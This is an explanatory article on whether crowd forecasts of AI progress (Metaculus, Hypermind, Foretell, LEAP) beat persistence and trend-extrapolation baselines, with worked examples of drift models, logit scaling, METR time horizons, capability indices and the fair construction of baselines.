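# Do crowd forecasts of AI progress beat simple trend extrapolation?

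## What is being compared, and why use a simple rule as the yardstick?

Forecasts of AI progress predict measurable quantities, such as the best score on a test, the computing power used to train a system, or the revenue of the companies that sell it. Several organisations collect these predictions from large groups of people and combine them into one figure, called a crowd forecast. Most of these quantities also have a record of past values, so anyone with that record can forecast them without judgment by applying a fixed rule, such as repeating the last value. Forecasters call the result a naive baseline. Comparing the crowd forecast with this baseline tests whether the crowd's effort makes the forecast more accurate.

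In August 2021, for example, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for paid forecasters at the company Hypermind to predict what the record score on MATH would be on June 30, 2022. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems that a system must answer without multiple-choice options. The record at the time was 6.9%.

The simplest baseline is persistence, which needs only the current record and predicts that it will stay at 6.9%. A trend baseline needs at least two dated records and a decision about what sort of growth to continue. If the record had been 4.9% a year earlier (an invented figure), a linear trend would add two points a year and predict a little under 9% for June 2022. But MATH was only months old and few systems had scores on it, so there was hardly any trend to measure. Anyone who wanted a trend would have had to take one from older tests, using their judgment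 to choose which ones.

A crowd forecast needs people with a reason to try, a question they all read the same way, and some method of combining their answers, but it doesn't need a trend line. People can use information that past scores don't contain, such as a rumour about a large model in training or a new way of prompting. They can also hold beliefs that make their forecasts less accurate, such as a settled conviction that language models cannot do mathematics.

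### How a crowd forecast comes about

Metaculus is a public website where anyone may forecast, mostly for reputation and sometimes for prizes. On a numeric question, each user builds a probability distribution over a range of values from up to five curves with adjustable weights. The range may have closed ends, as for a percentage, or open ones, which let users put some probability on values beyond it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the Community Prediction as a time-weighted median of all forecasters. Under the formula that users of the site have described, forecasts are ordered from oldest to newest and the nth gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, someone about fourteen places behind the newest counts half as much as the newest. Because people can revise their forecasts until the question closes, the crowd forecast changes over time, and any comparison has to pick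 a date.

Hypermind recruits its forecasters and pays them by accuracy. Its software also seems to have affected their forecasts. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), one participant recalled that an early version capped the width of distributions, which forced some forecasters to give narrower ranges than they wanted. The participant also recalled that the site plotted current values next to the question, and suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters' predictions down toward those values. If so, the crowd's forecasts were already drawn slightly toward the persistence baseline.

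Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, went further by giving forecasters the past values of each quantity they were asked to predict. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. They answered by assigning probabilities to a handful of ranges. On one question about money raised by US tech startups in the second half of 2021, the crowd put 48% on $17–21 billion and 28% on the range above, with the rest spread over three other ranges, according to an archived copy of CSET-Foretell. CSET then ran a statistical projection on the same past values and subtracted it from the crowd's figure. The difference, called the trend departure, is useful because the crowd had seen the past values when it made a forecast that differed from the projection. Foretell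 became part of a US government forecasting programme called INFER in January 2022, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*.

Survey panels collect forecasts in separate rounds instead of continuously. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, sends a new set of questions every month to more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute chooses the experts for their standing in computer science, economics, industry or policy, and usually reports each group's median answer. Many of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, so most of the panel's accuracy is still unknown.

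### What the questions ask, and who decides the answer

Benchmark records are the most familiar subject of these forecasts, but there are several others. Steinhardt's *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021) lists six questions, two of them geopolitical. One of those was about how the largest Chinese machine-learning experiment would compare with the largest American one in computing power. The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid Hypermind $121,124 to work with Metaculus on a tournament about hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact. Foretell asked about job postings and defence contracts. LEAP asks about electricity use and the share of working hours in which people use generative AI.

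These quantities behave differently, which matters for any rule that extrapolates them. A record score can rise or stay flat but never fall, and it can't exceed 100%. Revenue and training compute have no nearby ceiling and tend to grow exponentially. Job postings and survey percentages move both up and down. Some questions have no past data to extrapolate, such as whether a company will raise its own rating of a model's danger. A crowd can still answer those, but they fall outside the comparison.

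Scoring a forecast also requires deciding what happened, and the rules for records are fairly strict. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a question about a large multiple-choice exam for language models, reuses Hypermind's wording. The answer is the highest score by June 30 of each year from a model not trained on the exam's own data. The model need not be public, but the score must appear in a paper or an official company announcement, with a named leaderboard as the fallback in doubtful cases.

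So a record can exist inside a company for months before it counts. The forecaster who recalled Hypermind's capped distributions in a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 post had not forecast on the question about this exam, because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. That knowledge is a clear example of information that the past series doesn't contain, and most crowds will have very little of it.

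A question's wording can also leave unclear what counts. In 2023, readers disagreed over whether a version of GPT-4 that could run code was eligible for the MATH record. One said nothing in the Metaculus text ruled it out. Another replied that the questions had assumed no calculator, since a short script can brute-force many competition problems. Such a dispute changes the outcome for both the crowd and the baseline, but perhaps not equally, because the past scores used for the baseline all came from systems that couldn't run code. Some questions never resolve clearly. Coefficient Giving (2023) counted 69 unambiguous resolutions among the 111 questions in one Metaculus AI tournament as of June 2023.

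### Three baselines, from easy to hard

The uniform baseline treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. For MATH in 2022, with a range from 0 to 100%, it gives an even chance that the record will pass 50%. It also gives a 7% chance that the record will fall below its current 6.9%, which is impossible, so anyone who knows the current score can make a better forecast.

Yet platforms most often report against the flat distribution. The Metaculus "Baseline score" compares a numeric forecast with it, and Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus used the same baseline when they reviewed 88 resolved AI questions that had a number or a date as the answer. On an error measure where lower is better, the Community Prediction averaged 0.096 and the flat distribution 0.172. They concluded that the crowd robustly outperforms naive baselines. That is true for this baseline,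 and it rules out the criticism they were answering, that the crowd was guessing at random. It leaves open whether the crowd did any better than simple trend extrapolation.

Persistence, which predicts no change from the latest value, is harder to beat because it uses recent data. It is still easy to beat on a quantity that keeps rising. A point forecast does so whenever it has the direction right and predicts less than twice the true change. If AI revenue has risen every year, the direction is easy to predict, and the forecast has a wide margin for error on the size of the increase. Beating persistence on such a series shows little more than that the crowd expected growth.

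The trend baseline assumes the quantity will keep changing at its past average rate, so forecasters get no credit for predicting that it will rise, or even that it will rise by about as much as last year. They get credit only for predicting whether growth will speed up, slow down or stop, which is what people would like to hear from experts. A crowd might do very well against the first two baselines and do no better than this one.

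A trend baseline is harder to beat than a "no change" baseline when the quantity grows steadily. But when a series drifts with no direction, last year's change is mostly noise. The trend baseline carries that noise forward, so "no change" may be harder to beat.

### Why an error means nothing by itself

CSET-Foretell asked forecasters how many US job postings in the third quarter of 2020 would require machine-learning skills. The median forecast was 37,271, about 5% below the actual figure of 39,364. Whether that is a good forecast depends on how much postings usually change from one quarter to the next. A 5% error is good if they typically change by 30%, but if they hardly change, repeating the previous quarter's figure would have been more accurate.

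Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers an AI Digest survey of 421 people, and two of the survey's questions illustrate the point with real outcomes. One was about OSWorld, a benchmark of simple tasks on a computer desktop. The record score was 24.5% when people answered, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The other was about the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. That share had been around 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%.

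The crowd missed by 12.6 points on OSWorld and 1.4 points on public concern, so in raw points the OSWorld forecast looks far worse. Epoch AI does not score either forecast against persistence, but its figures make the comparison possible. On OSWorld, a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 48 points, so the crowd's error was about a quarter of the baseline's. On public concern, "no change" would have missed by about a fifth of a point, and the crowd's error was five to eight times as large, depending on which months supply the starting value. The size of a miss is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much the quantity changed.

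A value can be compared with the last one observed, but Page and colleagues instead divided its distance from a projection by the width of the projection's 95% interval. In 2019, trade between the United States and China was $109 billion below CSET's projection, whose interval was $71 billion wide, giving a departure of 1.5. For 2021, the Foretell crowd expected a larger shortfall of $142 billion, but the departure was only 0.9 because the historical data now included the unusual 2019 figure, which had widened the interval to $156 billion.

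### What it takes to add information

Comparing the crowd with a trend baseline tests whether the crowd adds anything to what anyone could predict from the past data. For a single question, let T be the baseline's prediction, C the crowd's and Y the outcome. The crowd is closer to the outcome than the baseline when C − T has the same sign as Y − T and is less than twice its size. In other words, the crowd has to depart from the trend in the right direction without overshooting the outcome by as much as the trend missed it.

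The median expert in LEAP, for example, expects white-collar employment in the US to grow by 2% by 2030, while extrapolating the trend gives 6.8%. The experts will beat the trend if growth is below 4.4%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A single result like this could easily be luck, so the comparison needs many questions.

A crowd can lose to the trend and still know something useful. Suppose its forecasts always depart from the trend in the right direction, but three times too far. The crowd would lose every time, yet someone who noticed the pattern and cut each departure to a third would forecast perfectly. One test is therefore whether the crowd beats the baseline. A second test, which is easier to pass, is whether the baseline improves when the crowd's forecast is given some weight.

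Calibration is different from both of these. It is about whether events that people call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Metaculus devoted a good part of its review to calibration and found that 64 yes-or-no questions were too few to reject the idea that its community was perfectly calibrated. But a forecaster who always reported the trend, with a margin of error based on how far trends have missed before, could also be well calibrated without adding anything to the trend.

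Crowds usually beat individual forecasters, but this tells us little about whether they beat a simple trend. Metaculus explains that a median is less noisy and less biased than most of the forecasts that go into it, and *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best* examines whether a few accomplished forecasters can match the whole community. But a median cancels only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone underrates the next model in the same way, the crowd can outdo nearly all its members and still do worse than a straight line drawn through past results. We can't detect this from the scores that a platform publishes. For *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), Metaculus lists a Baseline score of 55.3 for the community, which compares it with a flat distribution, and a Peer score of 46.5, which compares it with other forecasters. Both scores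 are good, but neither is calculated using past results on MATH.

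## How is a naive extrapolation of an AI quantity built?

A trend baseline takes a few minutes to calculate, but it requires choosing which past values to use, what scale to put them on and how to measure their average change. Projecting that change forward is simple arithmetic. It is harder to estimate how far off the projection is likely to be, and a baseline needs that estimate to compete with a crowd that gives probabilities.

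### Picking the series

Most questions about AI capabilities are about record scores, so the usual series is the running record, which includes each system that scored higher than every system released before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this series and checked it against three others. The first included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day. One repeated the latest record until the next arrived, and the other drew a straight line between records. Epoch AI added the straight-line version because frequent releases can otherwise look like fast progress. Its main conclusions held for all four series.

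A record also depends on how people ran the test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With a simple scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its commands), the model fixed about 33% of them. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. A series that switched from the first setup to the second would rise by about 29 percentage points even though the model stayed the same.

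The method below also needs values at equal intervals, such as the record at the end of each year. The forecaster has to choose the starting year without looking at the outcome.

### Continuing the average change

Compute, revenue and prices tend to change by a percentage each year, so forecasters take logarithms first. Constant percentage growth then becomes a straight line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this approach to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

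y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the quantity in year t, and μ is the drift, the average change in y per year. The last term, n(t), is that year's random shock, which averages zero and has standard deviation K. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value of y plus τ times the estimated drift.

The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. This equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out. So the slope of the forecast depends on only two data points. The others affect only the estimate of K, which determines the width of the interval.

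If the model is right, the forecast error has variance

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from the new shock each year. The shocks stay in the series, so after τ years their variances add up to τK². The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same error every year, so after τ years the variance from this error is τ²K²/m. New shocks account for most of the uncertainty until the horizon equals the number of past changes, when the two terms are equal. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from the drift.

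K must also be estimated from the same few changes, which adds more uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. This multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 3 with four past changes and 1.07 with thirty.

As an invented example, suppose the largest AI training run at the end of each of five successive years used 10^24.0, 10^24.5, 10^25.3, 10^25.7 and 10^26.3 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computing work). The exponent rose by 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean rise is 0.575, which means compute multiplies by about 3.8 each year, and the standard deviation is 0.171. With four changes (m = 4), a 90% interval extends 2.353 standard errors either side of the forecast.

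| Horizon | Forecast (log₁₀ FLOP) | τ + τ²/m | 90% interval | Same interval as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26.88 | 1.25 | ±0.45 | 2.8 times up or down |
| 2 years | 27.45 | 3 | ±0.70 | 5 times up or down |
| 5 years | 29.18 | 11.25 | ±1.35 | 22 times up or down |

A normal distribution would have given ±0.31 for the first year, which is far too narrow for a slope based on four changes. But the t distribution puts about a 3% probability on next year's value being below 26.3, even though a record cannot decrease. A simple fix is to move that 3% to "no change".

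A common alternative is to fit a regression line through all five points. For this series the choice makes little difference, since the line predicts 26.90 for next year. But if the last value had jumped to 27.0, the line would predict 27.46 and the random walk 27.75, because the regression treats the jump as a temporary deviation and the random walk treats it as permanent. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. The random walk also makes more sense for a series of records, because a regression line can pass below the current record and predict a lower value.

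They tested the error formula by forecasting from each past date using only the previous five changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because one year's shock partly carries over into the next. A version of the model that allowed for this matched the errors well. If AI compute behaves the same way, the intervals in the table should be about 1.4 times as wide, and the two-year interval would extend close to a factor of ten in each direction.

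Forecasts improved as the number of past changes rose to 16, but few AI series have that many comparable years. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, and AI training compute grows much faster than most of the 53 studied. Even for solar modules, which had 33 years of changes and a price falling about 10% a year, the method gave a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

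Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their full history, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known to do. The errors they report therefore apply to technologies that kept improving.

### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Taking logarithms doesn't work for a percentage score, because the extrapolation can still pass 100%. If the record rose from 60% to 75% in a year, a linear extrapolation adds 15 points a year and reaches 105% after two more years. A log-linear one multiplies by 1.25 each year and reaches 117%.

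The logit scale uses odds instead. A score of 60% means 1.5 right answers for each wrong one, and 75% means 3, so going from 60% to 75% doubles the odds. Two more doublings give odds of 12, or a score of 92%. As the trend continues, the odds keep growing and the score approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The interval should also be calculated on the logit scale, which makes it lopsided when converted back to percentages. One logit unit either side of 92% gives a range of 82% to 97%, which extends 10 points below the forecast but only 5 above it.

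The maximum achievable score may be below 100%, since some benchmarks contain questions with wrong answer keys. If a tenth of the questions are faulty and the true maximum is 90%, the forecaster should divide both scores by 0.9 before taking odds. The same rise from 60% to 75% then leads to a forecast of 87%, whereas the uncorrected forecast of 92% exceeds the maximum. Multiple-choice tests also have a minimum expected score above zero, because guessing among four options earns 25% on average. Epoch AI corrects for both limits on one of its benchmarks by subtracting the guessing rate and rescaling the remainder.

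Scores close to zero are harder to fix. On the logit scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. On a benchmark of 100 questions, one extra right answer could double the odds and set the slope of the forecast.

### Predicting a score through another variable

When a benchmark has few past scores, forecasters can bring in data from elsewhere. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of doing so. Two of them predict the score directly, with an S-shaped curve fitted either to release date or to training compute. (They adjusted compute for models trained on more data than is efficient for their size.)

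The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from date or compute, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. One measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. A model's rating rises when it wins, and rises more when it beats a strong opponent. The other measure was the first principal component (PC-1), a weighted average of scores on many benchmarks, with the weights set to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

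In the two-step routes, the straight line was fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or cheaper model outperformed. The S-shaped curve was fitted to every model, on the assumption that models with the same general capability get the same score whether or not they are at the frontier. Being able to use every model in the second step is the main advantage of this approach, because few models are at the frontier.

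The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it on all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
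|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting from release date through PC-1 was the most accurate method, with a typical error of about 8 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting directly from the date. Date predicted frontier scores better than compute did because it reflects everything that improves over time, including better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. In a separate test on all models, date was the worst single predictor. A small, cheap model released today scores far below the record, so its date is a poor guide to its score.

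Forecasting technology costs is partly similar to forecasting AI progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared plain time trends with experience curves, which predict a technology's cost from how much of it people have made so far. The two methods' errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size.

The ranking of the six routes is less certain than it looks in the table. The backtest had few frontier models, and some test windows covered only two months, so the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be luck. None of the six was a persistence baseline, so the backtest also can't show whether the top route beats a forecast of no change over such short periods.

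Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts with the runner-up method, which uses release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict benchmark scores, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. They applied it to three benchmarks of AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified, which a crowd also forecast. To get a distribution, they refitted the forecasting model on 10,000 random resamples of the data. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they estimated that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

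### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Individual benchmarks are awkward to extrapolate because they don't last. Models score near zero for a while, improve quickly and then run into the ceiling, often within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a longer series by joining benchmarks together. Their model for the score of one AI system on one benchmark is

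score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ reverses the logit, turning any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

Two systems that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other systems took both tests. Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, built such a scale by fitting an equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The equation didn't use dates, but the capability of the leading models still rose in a fairly straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-5 scored 2.65 on this scale, and continuing the line gives about 4.4 in October 2028.

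The index can then forecast scores on a particular benchmark, even a new one. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 3 and slope 2 (invented values). A model at 2.65 should score 33% on it, and a model one year further along the trend, at 3.2, should score 60%. The weak point is the difficulty estimate, D. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates D for the newest benchmarks, where nearly every score is still close to zero, and this would make the forecasts too low.

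Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. A straight line fitted up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They chose the date because it was the worst possible one for the extrapolation, so a slight miss is a fairly good result.

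When the line was allowed one bend, the bend fell in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Later evidence of acceleration is stronger. Epoch AI tried eight curves on each of four measures of capability, fitting each curve to early data and testing it on the next six months. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

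Growth seems to have sped up again since then. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' measure. That was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 a year before (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). The 20-point gain is approximate because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

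Anthropic fitted a trend line to eight of its own models, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't reproduce that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

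Straight lines fitted to these indices have tended to give forecasts that are too low, because the slope has risen. The drift formula accounts for shocks around a constant slope and uncertainty about that slope, but not for changes in the slope.

### Exponential or S-shaped?

The best-known dispute over extrapolating AI progress concerns a data series from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR timed people on a range of software tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. A model's METR time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a log scale, the record-setting models fell very close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98. METR also fitted an S-shaped curve, which would bend only far in the future.

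*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models in METR's data and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, which had already passed. The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's curve, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

Most of that difference comes from the scale on which errors were measured. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true value for a model at 4 minutes and for another at 4 hours. The two errors are equal on the log scale, but on the raw scale they are 4 minutes and 240 minutes, so the second counts 3,600 times as much after squaring. A fit on the raw scale therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and can miss the years of steady doubling before them. Ge and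 colleagues also acknowledge that they measured the curve's errors on the same data used to fit it.

Their theoretical argument is better than their fitted curve. They argue that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, and that overall capability is the product of several technologies. Scaling up the basic language model drove the early growth. When that slowed, training models to reason kept capability growing, which made the growth look like one continuous exponential. If nothing replaces reasoning, growth stops. In their fit, growth from the basic models began to slow in November 2024 and growth from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026, so their forecast and METR's stay close until about July 2026 and then diverge.

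Someone who expects the exponential to continue can accept nearly all of this if they also assume that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, as they have for the past decade. Past data can't show whether they will, because an S-curve well before its bend looks just like an exponential. Ge and colleagues themselves call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast.

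The single S-curve has since failed. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the bend. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting their index into METR time horizons puts o3, released in April 2025, at a little under two hours, so the ceiling should be around four hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above the ceiling.

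An exponential can also predict too little progress, as Cotra's forecast shows. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, one model covered much of the distance, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

The version with two technologies is harder to test, since it predicted a plateau only from the middle of 2026. In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Results on tasks that a computer can check show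 no sign of the plateau. Models did worse on work that needed judgment. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

A middle position is that growth will slow without stopping. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their compute. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once it is a large part. METR's October assessment suggests faster growth instead, at least at Anthropic, though the slowdown could still come in 2027.

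The same AI progress can accurately be called steady or explosive, depending on the measuring scale. A straight line on Ho and colleagues' index is an exponential in METR time horizons, because one year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale exists on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, so neither description is right in itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

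A baseline built on METR time horizons relies on estimates that METR revises. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026. That raises the extrapolated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold over one year, and from 21-fold to 48-fold over two, with no change in the models. Changing how the analysis treats the time humans take on tasks has less effect on the slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the time horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

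An extrapolation of this series is also a poor guide to other quantities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from index scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their models' use in real work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasting how long AI agents can work unaided inside a company therefore requires a baseline built from that company's own past figures, very few of which are public so far.

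## What makes the baseline a fair opponent?

A crowd forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but researchers usually build the baseline once they know the outcome and often how the crowd did. Choices such as the starting year, scale and set of models nearly always have more than one reasonable answer. A researcher could therefore help the crowd by picking a weak but defensible baseline, or hurt it by trying rules until one beats it. The timing of the question and the software that collects the forecasts can also favour one side.

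### What each side could have known

A fair comparison needs one information cutoff, a date after which neither side may use new data. The baseline can therefore use only scores published by that date, which is a stricter test than whether the model had been released by then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some models aren't measured until a while after release and that others are never measured. A series downloaded today can therefore include a score published months after the cutoff for a model released before it.

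Revised data can also make a baseline unfair. In December 2025, METR's published time horizon was 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a 26-fold difference. After METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the figures were 214 and 3.5 minutes, a 61-fold difference. The new figures are probably better, but a baseline for a forecast made in December has to use the old ones, because the crowd could see only those.

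The choice of rule can also introduce hindsight. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models, which was a sensible way to test whether progress had sped up. But those lines would be an unfair baseline for a crowd that forecast in early 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, because nobody would have thought to divide the data that way. Testing the lines on later data doesn't remove the advantage, since the people who listed the candidate rules already knew about reasoning models.

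Epoch AI tried eight curves on four versions of each series, and at least one of the resulting 32 combinations for each measure is likely to come close to any outcome. Even with only five unrelated extrapolation rules, a crowd with an even chance against each would lose to at least one 97% of the time. Real rules tend to give similar forecasts, so the true figure is lower, but picking the best rule after seeing the results still favours the baseline. Epoch AI limited its own freedom to choose by naming six months in advance as the main one of its five forecasting horizons.

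Someone who chooses a trend line after the outcome is known can be influenced by remembering it. People who test language models as forecasters have a similar problem, because a model may have seen the outcome in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the answers. Publishing the baseline on the day of the crowd forecast solves the problem for trend lines in the same way.

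The crowd can have an unfair advantage too, if its forecast is made later than the baseline's. Suppose a question opens in January about a benchmark's record at the end of the year. The record is 40% in January and jumps to 65% in September. A crowd forecast made in October starts from 65% and covers only three months, while a baseline made in January has to cover twelve months starting from 40%. For a fair comparison, the baseline should be recalculated from the October record. A single announcement can create a large gap between the two starting points, as OpenAI's announcement of o3 did in December 2024.

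The baseline should get every score that was public at the cutoff, including any that the crowd overlooked, because finding the latest published score is part of a forecaster's job. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters made their first predictions around July, just after Google's Minerva model had raised the record on MATH to 50%. Many of them had apparently missed the news, and their 95th percentile for the 2024 record was 55%. A persistence baseline would have started at 50%.

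### Wrong starting values and limits on answers

Question pages often show a current value, which may be wrong. Until METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake on March 3, 2026, its published time horizons for recent models were up to 25% too high. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about six weeks of growth. The mistake would have made both crowd and baseline forecasts from February less accurate, so the comparison between them stays roughly fair.

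If the question page shows an old record and a newer one is public elsewhere, the baseline should use the newer one. But if nobody has measured the latest model yet, the baseline should keep the last published score. Forecasters who have used the model may guess that it will beat the record, and they deserve credit for that.

Limits on what forecasters can enter put the crowd at a disadvantage against the baseline. Hypermind, for example, capped the width of forecasts. One contestant thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap, his 90% interval for the 2022 MMLU record would have included the result. But his MATH forecast missed without reaching the cap, and he thought a wider one would very probably have missed too.

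A closed answer range can put forecasters at an unfair disadvantage. If the highest answer allowed on a question about training compute is 10^27 FLOP and the outcome is 10^27.4, no forecaster could have put any probability on the right answer, but an unrestricted trend baseline could. The baseline should therefore have the same limits, with any probability above the range moved to its top value. If the platform capped the spread of forecasts, the baseline needs that cap too. Comparing only the medians is cruder but avoids most of the problem. A range of 0 to 100% for a percentage score is harmless because the outcome can't fall outside it.

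### Which years to include

Suppose an index of AI capability had these values (all invented), and a crowd's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 144.

| End of year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 121 | 130 |

The index rose by an average of 6 points a year over its full history, which gives a forecast of 142, and by 9 a year over the last two years, which gives 148. If the outcome is 147, the crowd's forecast, which misses by 3 points, beats the full-history baseline, which misses by 5, but loses to the recent one, which misses by 1.

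Either window is easy to defend. Growth seems to have sped up in 2023, and the full-history average mostly reflects the slower years before that. But the recent window contains only two changes, and under the drift formula, a slope estimated from two changes has 2.5 times the variance of one estimated from five. Nobody in 2024 could have known whether the speed-up or the extra variance would matter more.

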